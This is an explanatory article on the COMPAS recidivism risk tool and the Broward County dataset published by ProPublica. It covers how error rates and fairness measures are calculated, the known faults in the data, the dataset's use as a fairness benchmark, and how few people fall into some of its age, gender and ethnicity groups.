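# Age, gender and ethnicity disparities in the COMPAS recidivism data, and the problem of small groups

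## What COMPAS is and how its errors are counted

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial risk assessment tool developed by Northpointe, now called equivant. Courts, jails and prisons in the United States use it to estimate how likely a person is to commit a new offence. The company's FAQ page, *Let's Connect the Dots*, describes COMPAS as a set of web-based tools to help agencies decide on the placement, supervision and case management of offenders.

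Outside the courts, COMPAS is best known for a data file that the American news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. The file, known as the Broward dataset, became a standard test set for research on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated predictions treat groups of people differently. Barenstein (2019) observed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that a growing number of studies were using it to test rival definitions of fairness. The best-known comparison in the file is between two large groups, Black and white defendants. But the file also records age and gender, and splitting the defendants by ethnicity, age and gender at once produces some groups of a few dozen people or fewer. What researchers can learn about such a group depends on how they count errors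 and how many people each count is based on.

### From questionnaire to score

Defendants answer some of the 137 questions in a COMPAS assessment, and the rest are answered from criminal records, ProPublica reported. The questions cover criminal history, social environment, personality and attitudes, according to Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft study of the tool in a New Mexico jail. COMPAS Core, the version that Severson describes, has 43 scales. Some predict behaviour and others identify needs that a programme might address. Each risk scale uses its own subset of the answers. The violent recidivism scale has five inputs, two of which are ages: current age and age at first arrest. The other three are history of violence, history of noncompliance, and vocational and educational problems.

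The software converts each raw result into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the results of a reference population. The scores are deciles, so a score of 8 puts a defendant in the eighth tenth of that population, counting up from the lowest risk. It does not mean an 80 percent chance of a new offence. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, though jurisdictions can set different cutoffs. Northpointe has published which variables enter each risk scale but keeps the weights secret, so outsiders cannot fully reconstruct how a defendant's answers produced a score.

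Most defendants in Broward County filled in the questionnaire when they were booked into jail. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the method article behind ProPublica's investigation, each pretrial defendant received at least three scores, for the risk of recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. The county used the tool mainly to decide whether to release or hold a defendant before trial. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's main story, that the county also used the scores in setting bond amounts. The practice was several years old by then. Florida State University had evaluated COMPAS as an instrument for pretrial decisions in its *Broward County Jail Forecast, Risk Assessment Evaluation, and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a 2009 and 2010 project with funding from the county sheriff.

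"COMPAS score" on its own means the Risk of Recidivism score. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, this score is meant to predict a new misdemeanor or felony within two years of the assessment.

### Where agencies use COMPAS in 2026

COMPAS is still in use. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' 2026 *Risk and Needs Assessments Dashboard FAQs* list it as the assessment instrument of the state's Department of Correction. People in the department's custody who are rated medium or high risk receive a second assessment to identify the specific needs behind their offending.

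Classification staff at the Bernalillo County jail in New Mexico use COMPAS to choose a person's custody level within 72 hours of admission. Severson found that they override its recommendation in about 4.8 percent of cases. The jail wants to predict misconduct in custody rather than a new arrest after release, so results from Broward do not automatically apply there.

Broward's pretrial program has probably stopped using the tool. OPPAGA's *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), a yearly review by the Florida legislature's research office, counts ten risk assessment tools among the state's 33 surveyed programs in 2024 and names nine of them, none of which is COMPAS. For 2023, OPPAGA counted nine tools and named them all, again without COMPAS. These lists are not proof, because they rely on survey answers from pretrial programs, and a court or jail may use a tool that the local program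 does not.

### The dispute of 2016

Angwin and colleagues reported in May 2016 that COMPAS made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate but in opposite directions. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants had received a medium or high score almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants had more often received a low score. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, objecting in equivant's *Response to ProPublica* that the journalists' statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that goes on to reoffend. The company said that, by the statistics it considered correct, its scales were "equally accurate for blacks and whites", in that a given score carried about the same chance of a new offence for both. Both sides used the same data, and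 much of their disagreement was about which people to count in the denominator.

### Four measures from one table

ProPublica counted the outcomes of 7,214 defendants for whom it had at least two years of information. On the ten-point scale, it counted scores of 4 or less as low risk and scores of 5 or more as higher risk. It chose this cutoff because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones. The original table labels the higher-risk column "High", which is easy to misread because the column also includes medium scores.

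| | Low (1 to 4) | Labelled higher risk (5 to 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| Reoffended | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

The rows show whether people reoffended, and the columns show what COMPAS had predicted. "Reoffended" means two-year recidivism, which is a new offence recorded within two years of scoring. The record depends on arrest, so a person who committed a crime but was never caught is counted in the upper row, as not having reoffended.

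The base rate is the share of all defendants who reoffended. It ignores the scores altogether. Adding up the lower row gives 1,216 + 2,035 = 3,251 people, and 3,251 / 7,214 = 45.1 percent. (This figure needs a caution, because Barenstein found an important error in the way ProPublica put together its two-year data.)

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new offence on record (the upper row) whom COMPAS scored as higher risk. There are 2,681 + 1,282 = 3,963 people in that row, and COMPAS put 1,282 of them in the higher-risk column, so the rate is 1,282 / 3,963 = 32.35 percent. If a judge goes by the score, these 1,282 people may sit in jail or pay a larger bond to prevent an offence they were not going to commit.

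The false negative rate is the share of people who reoffended that had a low score. The lower row contains the 3,251 people who reoffended. Of these, 1,216 had a low score, so the rate is 1,216 / 3,251 = 37.40 percent.

Positive predictive value, which is calculated down a column instead of along a row, is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffended. There were 1,282 + 2,035 = 3,317 people with that label, and 2,035 of them reoffended, so the value is 2,035 / 3,317 = 0.61. A judge would want this number when a defendant has a score of 7 and the outcome is still unknown. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that such a person is labelled higher risk.

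People often confuse these two rates because both count the same 1,282 defendants in the table as errors. Dividing 1,282 by the 3,963 people who did not reoffend gives a false positive rate of 32 percent. Dividing it by the 3,317 people labeled higher-risk gives the share of that group who did not reoffend, 39 percent, which is one minus the positive predictive value.

The 61 percent should be compared with the base rate, 45 percent, because higher-risk labels assigned at random would have had a positive predictive value near that. Angwin and colleagues instead cited it as evidence that the tool was "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". Overall accuracy, a separate measure, was 65.4 percent, since COMPAS classified 2,681 + 2,035 = 4,716 people correctly. Predicting "no new offence" for every defendant would have been right 54.9 percent of the time. The score does carry information about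 who reoffends, but not a great deal.

### What moves the numbers

Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, so it can fall even when both error rates stay the same. Suppose only 200 of 1,000 imaginary defendants reoffend, and the error rates are the same as in Broward. COMPAS would then label about 125 of the 200 reoffenders and about 259 of the other 800 defendants higher risk. Only 33 percent of those 384 people would be reoffenders.

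A similar effect probably explains the violence score's poor results. Only 20 percent of the people it marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so, and violent recidivism is much rarer than recidivism in general. ProPublica counted 652 cases among the 4,020 defendants in its model of that score. Northpointe emphasized base rates for the same reason. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with equal error rates for both can still have different positive predictive values, and one with equal predictive values can still have different error rates.

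The error rates also depend on the cut-off. If it moved up from 5 to 8 and everybody's score stayed the same, fewer people who did not reoffend would be classified as higher risk, and more people who did reoffend would be classified as low risk. The false positive rate would fall and the false negative rate would rise.

Concordance measures how well the scores rank people, without using a cut-off. It is the share of pairs of defendants in which the one with the higher score is the one who reoffends, or who reoffends sooner. Guessing would get 50 percent. ProPublica found 63.6 percent using the three bands and 66.4 percent using all ten scores. Northpointe's validation study had reported 68 percent. All three figures are a little below the 70 percent that the company cites as a rule of thumb for satisfactory accuracy. Concordance is useful for judging the tool as a whole, but it cannot replace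 error rates in an argument about fairness, because it doesn't distinguish people wrongly held from people wrongly released.

### Comparing groups

To compare groups, a researcher builds the same four-cell table separately for each group and calculates the same ratios. The attributes are age, ethnicity and gender (the last two appear in the file as "race" and "sex"). An intersectional group is a set of people who share values on two or more attributes, such as Hispanic women under 25.

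Measurement can establish that ratios are unequal, but calling them unfair also requires a rule about which ratios should be equal. Researchers have proposed several such rules.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that predictions do not depend on group membership. Among all 7,214 defendants, 46 percent have the higher-risk label, so under demographic parity 46 percent of the women and 46 percent of the men would have it. The rule does not depend on who actually reoffended, so it is simple to check, but a perfectly accurate tool would break it wherever two groups reoffend at different rates.

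Equal opportunity takes the outcome into account by requiring that, among people with the same actual outcome, groups receive the positive prediction equally often. If "higher risk" is the positive prediction, then women who reoffended must get that label as often as men who reoffended, which means that their false negative rates must be equal. Applied to defendants who did not reoffend, the rule requires equal false positive rates, and ProPublica's headline finding was that COMPAS did not meet this requirement. Northpointe defended its tool by another standard, predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value to be the same for each group.

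These rules use different numbers of people, which matters a lot in a small group. Suppose an intersectional group has 40 members and reoffends at the overall base rate. Demographic parity can use all 40. The false positive rate uses only the 22 who did not reoffend, so if one of them had scored a 5 instead of a 4, the rate would be four and a half percentage points higher. The false negative rate uses only the other 18, so one person changes it by more than five percentage points.

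## How the Broward County dataset was made and where it is faulty

In a small group, one person can change the error rate by several percentage points, so it matters who was included in the data and who decided what counted as reoffending. ProPublica built the Broward dataset from records that county and state offices kept for their own purposes. Some of its choices still affect the results researchers publish.

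### From 18,610 people to 7,214

ProPublica chose Broward County because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. After a public records request, the Sheriff's Office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists discarded assessments from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people with a pretrial score.

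The scores came without records of what people had done before or after they were scored. ProPublica downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county Clerk's Office website, and added jail records from the Sheriff's Office and prison records from the Florida Department of Corrections. It matched the court records to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth, as Florida State University had done in its evaluation. A clerk's typing error could attach the wrong person's record to a score. ProPublica found errors in 15 of a random sample of 400 cases, a rate of 3.75 percent, with a margin of 1.8 percentage points either way. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 people in the main file have a faulty match. These errors add only a little noise to results for thousands of defendants, but a group of 40 would contain one or two of them on average.

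Barenstein traced how ProPublica reduced the 11,757 people further. ProPublica dropped 719 people because it could find no case or arrest information for them. It also dropped everyone with one of the last 756 identification numbers, for no reason that Barenstein could find, although many of them had been scored early enough to be included. The two groups overlap, and removing them left 10,331 people. A filter for two years of follow-up reduced these to the 7,214 people whose records ProPublica used to calculate its error rates.

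The regressions use a smaller file of 6,172 people. They adjust for the seriousness of the current charge, so ProPublica had to know which charge had led to each score, and the records did not always make this clear. It matched a case to a score if the arrest or charge date fell within 30 days of the assessment, and left the person out if it found no such case. A table of scores against outcomes doesn't require the charge, so it can include the other 1,042 people. Error rates from the larger file and regression estimates from the smaller one therefore describe somewhat different populations.

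The Sheriff's Office recorded defendants' ethnicity as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Native American, and marked 343 people as "Other". In *It's COMPASlicated*, a critique of the file, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this scheme has no category for Pacific Islanders and treats Hispanic as a race, so nobody can be recorded as both Black and Hispanic. They also cited a study of other criminal justice records in which officers' entries for the same people were inconsistent, except for people designated as Black. If Broward's officers were no more consistent, the membership of the smaller ethnic groups is the least certain.

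### What counted as a new offence

In 2009, Northpointe defined recidivism as an arrest serious enough for fingerprinting that led to a charge and a court filing. ProPublica interpreted this as a criminal offence that led to a jail booking and took place after the offence that prompted the score. It excluded traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for older crimes.

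The charges came only from Broward County's courts. The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, a structured description of the file for researchers, warns that offences outside the county are missing from both defendants' criminal histories and the count of new offences. Barenstein added that people who left Florida or died may look like people who did not reoffend. These gaps lower the recorded reoffending rate by an amount nobody has measured. They would distort a comparison between groups only if one group moved away, or offended outside the county, more than another.

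Bao and colleagues also objected that a two-year window counts arrests made after the defendant's case has closed, when a pretrial prediction no longer applies. This is a stronger objection to Broward's use of the score in release decisions than to the score itself, which Northpointe designed to predict recidivism over two years.

### The two-year error

ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so the two-year recidivism file should include only people scored by 1 April 2014, who could be followed for two years. ProPublica applied this cutoff only to people who had not reoffended. *Predicting Crime*, an online text about the same data, quotes the rule from ProPublica's notebook, which kept anyone who had either reoffended within two years or spent at least two years at liberty. Under this rule, if two people were scored on the same day in November 2014, one who was back in jail by January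 stayed in the file, and one who was never arrested again dropped out.

Barenstein found the mistake by plotting defendants by the date of their score. The file includes 998 people scored after the cut-off date, all of them recidivists. As a result, it contains 3,251 two-year recidivists instead of 2,253, or 44 percent too many. Removing those 998 people lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

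| Percent, except first row | All, published | All, corrected | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 45 | 36 | 51 | 43 | 39 | 30 |
| Positive predictive value | 61 | 52 | 63 | 55 | 59 | 49 |
| False positive rate | 32.3 | 32.3 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| False negative rate | 37.4 | 37.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
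| Accuracy | 65.4 | 65.8 | 63.8 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

Correcting the mistake does not change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people without a new offence, because the mistake added no such people. The false negative rate barely changes, because COMPAS had labelled 62 percent of the surplus recidivists higher risk, against 63 percent of the other recidivists. ProPublica's main finding about Black and white defendants still holds.

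The correction slightly weakens Northpointe's defence. The gap in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants grows from about four percentage points to about six, and the gap in accuracy grows from three points to more than six. Northpointe had used the same file and also missed the error. The correction also reduces COMPAS's advantage over a blanket prediction of "no new offence" from about ten points to two. In the corrected file, the blanket prediction is right 63.8 percent of the time.

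Barenstein checked the correction in two ways, and both seem to support it. A survival analysis, which allows for different lengths of follow-up, estimated two-year recidivism at 34 percent among all 10,331 people, 46 percent in the published file and 37 percent in the corrected one. Moving the cut-off back to 15 January 2014 changed the corrected rate from 36.2 percent to 36.3 percent.

Barenstein's totals imply that surplus recidivists make up 15 percent of the Black defendants in the published file, 13 percent of the white defendants and 11 percent of everyone else. A group of 40 would contain five or six of them on average but could easily contain three or eight by chance, and each one raises the group's apparent base rate. ProPublica's violent recidivism data have the same fault. The smaller of the two files also leaves out people whose new offence was not violent, when it should count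 them as having no violent offence.

### Ages, dates and time in custody

ProPublica calculated each person's age as of early April 2016, when it collected the data, rather than the day COMPAS scored them. Barenstein wrote that some people may be up to two years younger than the file lists. The dates imply a larger error, since someone scored in January 2013 was more than three years older by April 2016. The file overstates everyone's age by at least a year. A defendant who was 23 when scored can therefore be listed in the 25-to-45 age group, so the youngest group is missing some people who belong in it.

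The other irregularities are smaller. In the file of 11,757 people, Barenstein counted 63 whose recorded time outside prison was negative and 688 with more than one scoring date. ProPublica had picked one date for each of the 688 by an unknown rule. Hardly any scores date from June and July 2013, a gap already in the county's data.

Custody is harder to deal with, because people in jail have less opportunity to commit a new offence that the file would record. ProPublica therefore kept non-recidivists only if they had spent two years out of custody, but it set no such condition for recidivists, so the file still slightly over-represents them. Barenstein estimated that fewer than 2 percent of recidivists had reoffended while in custody for the original offence, and that dropping these people would lower the recidivism rate by less than one percentage point.

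### Missing answers and puzzling scores

Most of what went into the score is not in the file. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to rebuild COMPAS from public data, and added probation records from the Clerk's Office to ProPublica's material. Five sets of questions feed the two recidivism scores. This is how many items in each set the researchers could compute:

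| Set of questions | Items available | Items in COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | 4 |
| History of violence | 8 | 9 |
| History of noncompliance | 3 | 5 |
| Vocation and education | 0 | 12 |
| Substance abuse | 0 | 10 |

That is 15 of 40 items. The missing ones include a defendant's school grades, whether the person has a job, and how hard it is for them to find work above the minimum wage. Without these items, nobody can recompute a COMPAS score or be sure why two groups have different scores. A regression that leaves out employment, for example, may attribute its effect to ethnicity or age. Rudin and colleagues criticized ProPublica's regressions for this problem and for their assumption about how the score depends on age. The criticism does not apply to a comparison of error rates, which needs only the score and the outcome.

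Some scores also look wrong given the criminal record listed with them. Rudin and colleagues listed 19 people with serious criminal histories and violence scores of 4 or less. One had 40 prior charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and the lowest possible score of 1. Missing answers cannot easily explain this, because according to Northpointe's documentation only the two age variables lower the raw score, so a long record should raise it whatever the other answers were. The researchers concluded that somebody had entered inputs wrongly or left them out, though they could not prove this or even establish that the scores were errors. Some of the records may instead belong to other people. If ProPublica mismatched about 270 people, 19 odd cases are not surprising. The direction of this fault is unknown, but it probably weakens the apparent link between scores and outcomes.

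Rudin and colleagues had to process the raw data from scratch, because ProPublica had published its analysis code but not the code that turned raw records into one row per person. They got 5,759 usable observations, compared with ProPublica's 6,172. When they repeated ProPublica's regression of the higher-risk label on these rows, the estimate for being Black rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.52 on the log-odds scale. The estimate for being female fell from 0.22 to 0.12, with a standard error of 0.09. The gender difference had looked firm, but it became hard to distinguish from zero after another team made its own reasonable decisions about how to process the same records.

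### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

The dataset's most serious weakness is that it records arrests and charges, not who committed a crime, and better record-keeping would not fix this. Bao and colleagues called this measurement bias, and argued that it is tied to ethnicity because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Restricting the outcome to violent crime may not solve the problem, since research they cited found that the likelihood of arrest for a violent offence still varied with characteristics of the offence, including race.

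A made-up example shows the effect unequal policing can have. Two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend. A tool treats the groups identically, labeling 65 percent of the reoffenders and 30 percent of the others in each group higher risk. But the police catch 75 percent of the reoffenders in the first group and 50 percent in the second, whatever their scores.

| Percent | True value, both groups | Recorded, 75 percent caught | Recorded, 50 percent caught |
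|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 59 | 44 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 30 | 35 | 39 |
| False negative rate | 35 | 35 | 35 |

A group that is policed more heavily appears to reoffend more. It also appears to have fewer false positives, because fewer of its reoffenders go uncaught and are recorded as not reoffending. If police watched Black defendants in Broward more closely, this alone would make the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found smaller than the true gap.

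Policing affects the score as well as the outcome, because prior arrests raise the score. Bao and colleagues quoted Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar and former public defender in New Orleans. She recalled that three past arrests were a bad sign for a white man there but indicated little about a Black man, because the police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. Heavier policing could therefore give people higher scores than their conduct warrants, which produces real false positives. The two effects work against each other in the recorded rate, and the file doesn't contain enough information to tell which is larger.

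Outside evidence, such as surveys asking people about offences the police never discovered, might help, but none exists for these defendants. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) examined unequal enforcement and risk assessment tools, but had to leave out COMPAS because its formula is secret. Detention creates another gap, because the data can show whether people would have reoffended only if a judge released them, and judges may not have released every group equally often.

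### How the file became a benchmark

ProPublica put its data and analysis code on the code-sharing site GitHub under the title *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. The files include the analysis notebook and a database of criminal histories, jail and prison time, demographics and scores. A researcher with a new method for making predictions fairer could download records of real people, including their ethnicity and outcomes, from a dataset already known for a famous controversy.

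Bao and colleagues attributed what happened next to how computer science publishes. Conference papers usually offer a method and use data only to show that it beats earlier methods. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later papers repeat the experiment for comparison, and reviewers may reject a paper that skips the established benchmark. Authors sometimes have less than a week to answer reviewers with a new experiment, so they use whatever data are free and ready.

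According to the COMPAS datasheet, ProPublica has not updated the dataset since 2017 and specified no licence for it. The full data contain the names of the defendants, who did not consent to their use.

By December 2025, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) had counted 30 studies that used COMPAS data in the software fairness literature alone. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) ranks COMPAS among the three datasets that fairness researchers use most often, along with an American census dataset on income and a German dataset on credit. It suggests FairGround, a broader collection of datasets from 2025, as a remedy for this reliance on a few datasets, but includes COMPAS among its own eight tests.

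### Versions in circulation

"The COMPAS dataset" can mean any of several files.

| People | Contents |
|---|---|
| 11,757 | Everyone with a pretrial score |
| 7,214 | ProPublica's two-year file, with 998 surplus recidivists |
| 6,216 | The two-year file after Barenstein's correction |
| 6,172 | ProPublica's regression file, limited to people with a matching charge |
| 5,759 | The regression sample as Rudin and colleagues rebuilt it |
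| 5,278 | Black and white defendants from the file of 6,172 |

The version on OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning data, is the last of these. It drops 894 people: every Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendant and everyone marked "Other". Researchers can use it to compare Black and white defendants, but not to study Hispanic women under 25, for example. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (October 2026) makes the same selection and reports a recidivism rate of 47.1 percent among its test cases. Barenstein's corrected figures for Black and white defendants give a rate of about 38 percent, so the 2016 error seems to remain uncorrected in this paper.

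Other versions of the dataset differ by a few rows or a few hundred. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a file of 6,167 people, *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses 6,128, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) has 5,050. The 2020 survey also wrongly describes the two-year period as starting at release from prison. These were pretrial defendants, and the period began when they were scored. The 2023 paper wrongly describes the file as the data on which Northpointe trained COMPAS.

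Many researchers get the data through AI Fairness 360, an IBM software package that bundles several datasets with methods for reducing bias. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses that version. The package's fairness methods, as *Where to Intervene?* notes, are built for attributes with two values, which steers users towards comparing one group with another and away from intersectional groups. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), which also uses the package, states that such benchmark datasets need no further preprocessing or cleaning. That is wrong for the Broward County data, as Barenstein had shown six years earlier.

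### Whether to go on using it

Bao and colleagues advised researchers not to use COMPAS, or other criminal justice data, as a generic example for testing a fairness method. Such tests reveal little about courts, but readers may assume otherwise. One of the team had repeatedly reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome for a defendant because the file codes it as the positive label. They preferred well-designed simulations when a method needs only some test data.

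*Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) tests ways of picking the top candidates from a ranked list while keeping each group's share within limits. It uses two lists, one of entrants to an Indian engineering exam and one of the 7,214 Broward County defendants. Selecting the top 100 defendants doesn't correspond to any obvious decision a court makes, though the mathematics may be sound.

The critique does not apply to all work with the file. Bao and colleagues did not object in principle to studies of a particular risk tool, and they encouraged partnerships with criminal justice researchers. The file is the relevant evidence on how COMPAS scored people in Broward County, despite its faults. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, credited the file with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but found several limits to its use as an all-purpose benchmark.

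Researchers usually justify keeping the dataset as a benchmark because it lets them compare new work with old. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the concerns of Bao and colleagues but still uses the data, because it improves on a method that was earlier demonstrated on COMPAS. It presents the results only as a technical comparison and cautions that no reliable ground truth exists. This is reasonable so long as both papers use the same rows, which the dataset's name alone doesn't guarantee, since versions in circulation range from 5,050 to 11,757 people.

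Another option is to alter the data. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) did this to keep the file's biases from swaying participants in an experiment on parole decisions. It sampled defendant profiles evenly across gender, ethnicity and recorded outcome, then switched protected characteristics between profiles until the groups had equal base rates. That suits an experiment about human judgement, but the profiles no longer show how real groups in Broward differed.

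Research on intersectional groups cannot use that approach because it needs a version of the dataset that still contains the smaller ethnic groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) trains a model on ProPublica's two-year file and checks the model across every combination of ethnicity, age and gender. That file contains the 998 surplus recidivists and the overstated ages.

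## How many people each age, gender and ethnicity group contains

Most people in the Broward dataset are men, and most are Black or white. The counts here cover the 6,172 people ProPublica included in its regressions. They come from Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a fairness-checking software library.

| | Men | Women | Total | Percent of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,626 | 549 | 3,175 | 51.4 |
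| White | 1,621 | 482 | 2,103 | 34.1 |
| Hispanic | 427 | 82 | 509 | 8.2 |
| Other | 285 | 58 | 343 | 5.6 |
| Asian | 29 | 2 | 31 | 0.5 |
| Native American | 9 | 2 | 11 | 0.2 |
| Total | 4,997 | 1,175 | 6,172 | 100 |

The file contains 1,347 people under 25, 3,532 between 25 and 45, and 1,293 over 45. It overstates everyone's age, so more than 1,347 were under 25 when COMPAS scored them.

Some of these groups are small partly because of how ProPublica filtered its records. *Fairness Scorer*, a page from another fairness library, FairLens, analyses a larger file of raw COMPAS scores with 577 rows for Hispanic women. The file has about 20,300 rows, more than the 18,610 people the Sheriff's Office had scored, so some people probably appear more than once, but it must still contain far more than 82 Hispanic women. It doesn't record later arrests, so it can only be used to compare scores.

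### How the groups multiply

Six ethnicities, two genders and three age bands make 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 groups defined by all three attributes. There are also broader groups, such as all women or all Hispanic people under 25. Counting "any" as an extra value of each attribute gives 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 combinations. One of these is the whole dataset, which leaves 83 groups. Eleven are defined by one attribute, 36 by two and 36 by three. Each defendant belongs to seven of these overlapping groups.

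The 36 three-way groups have an average of 171 members. The 12 groups of Black and white defendants contain 5,278 people, an average of 440 each. The 12 groups of Hispanic defendants and those marked "Other" average 71. The remaining 12 groups contain a total of 42 Asian and Native American people, and two of these groups are empty. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) set out to check a model's predictions for every one-, two- and three-way group, and found no Asian or Native American women under 25.

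Adding more attributes would soon leave very few people in each group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. It describes a possible European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which would produce 2,592 groups. A file the size of Broward's, divided into that many groups, would average between two and three people per group.

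*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) searched a version of the Broward data with 6,889 people for combinations of gender, age, ethnicity and marital status that contained fewer than ten people. It used four age bands, four ethnicities and seven kinds of marital status. To avoid counting the same gap repeatedly, it listed a combination only if every broader group containing it had at least ten people. Each category had at least ten people on its own, but the paper listed 65 combinations, 19 of which involved just two attributes. For example, only two people were both widowed and Hispanic.

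### Estimating a three-way group

No complete table of the 6,172 people by age, gender and ethnicity seems to have been published. Assuming that age has the same distribution in every gender and ethnicity group allows a rough estimate. People under 25 make up 21.8 percent of the file (1,347 of 6,172), so about 18 of the 82 Hispanic women would be under 25.

The assumption is false for the file as a whole. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, tested whether ages differed by ethnicity and found a difference far too large to be chance. The size of the resulting error can be checked in groups whose age split is known. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) reports enough counts from the same 6,172 people to work out several of these:

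| | People | Under 25, actual | Under 25, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4,997 | 1,101 | 1,091 |
| Women | 1,175 | 246 | 256 |
| Black | 3,175 | 809 | 693 |
| White | 2,103 | 347 | 459 |
| Native American | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Hispanic, Asian and other | 883 | 189 | 193 |

The method is accurate for gender but inaccurate for the two largest ethnic groups, and it overstates the number of young white defendants by about a third. It is close for the combined group in the last row, most of whom are Hispanic, so the estimate of 18 Hispanic women under 25 is probably not far off. The estimate would be 14 if Hispanic women had the same age split as white defendants, and 21 if they had the same split as Black defendants.

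### Hispanic women in a typical analysis

Researchers usually set aside part of the data to test a model on, and calculate its error rates from that part alone. Ferrara and colleagues set aside a third. A random third of the file contains 27 of the 82 Hispanic women on average, but could easily contain 20 or 35.

Each error rate uses only some of those 27. The counts in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* imply that 56 of the 82 did not reoffend, which leaves 26 who did. This table's figures for women under 25 are estimates that assume the same proportion reoffended.

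| | Hispanic women | Hispanic women under 25 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 82 | 18 |
| One-third test set | 27 | 6 |
| Test set, did not reoffend | 19 | 4 |
| Test set, reoffended | 9 | 2 |

The false positive rate for Hispanic women would therefore depend on about 19 people, and one more error would raise it by five percentage points. The rate for Hispanic women under 25 would depend on about four people, and one more error would raise it by 25 points.

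The counts in the last row are probably too high. Of the reoffenders in ProPublica's two-year file, 31 percent are there only because of the error that Barenstein found. If that share holds for Hispanic women, about eight of the 26 reoffenders should not be in the data, and the test set would contain six reoffenders instead of nine.

Smaller test sets are also common. The FairLens tutorial *COMPAS Recidivism* holds out the last fifth of the file, 1,235 people, including 109 Hispanic defendants, four Asian defendants and three Native Americans. Even when a random third of the file is held out, both Native American women end up in the training data about 44 percent of the time, and the test then produces no result for them.

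### What researchers do with the small groups

Most researchers avoid these problems by dropping or merging ethnic groups. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 69 publications that used the COMPAS data and could work out how 59 of them had handled ethnicity. Thirty-eight dropped some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept all six. Fifty-three of the 59 ended up with only two groups. Only the publication that kept all six had Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. The publications date from 2021 or earlier, but a smaller check of work from 2023 found much the same practices.

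The common methods differ in whose results they remove. This table applies each of them to the file of 6,172:

| Method | Three-way groups left | Smallest group by gender and ethnicity | Who loses a separate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge Asian and Native American into "Other" | 24 | 62 | 42 Asian and Native American people |
| Reduce ethnicity to white and non-white | 12 | 482 | All 4,069 non-white people, by ethnicity |
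| Drop everyone who is not Black or white | 12 | 482 | 894 people, who leave the file |
| Use two age bands, under 25 and 25 or over | 24 | 2 | 1,293 people over 45 |

Lee and colleagues moved Asian and Native American defendants into "Other" because together they were less than 1 percent of the sample. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) also has an "Others" group of 385 people, which matches the combined total of Asian, Native American and "Other" defendants. Merging keeps everyone in the data, but 343 of the 385 were already marked "Other", so the combined result mostly describes them. COMPAS labelled eight of the 11 Native Americans higher risk, compared with 85 of 385, or 22 percent, in the merged group, and the merged figure hides that difference. Eleven people are too few to say much about Native Americans in general, but a reader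 who sees "8 of 11" can judge how limited the evidence is.

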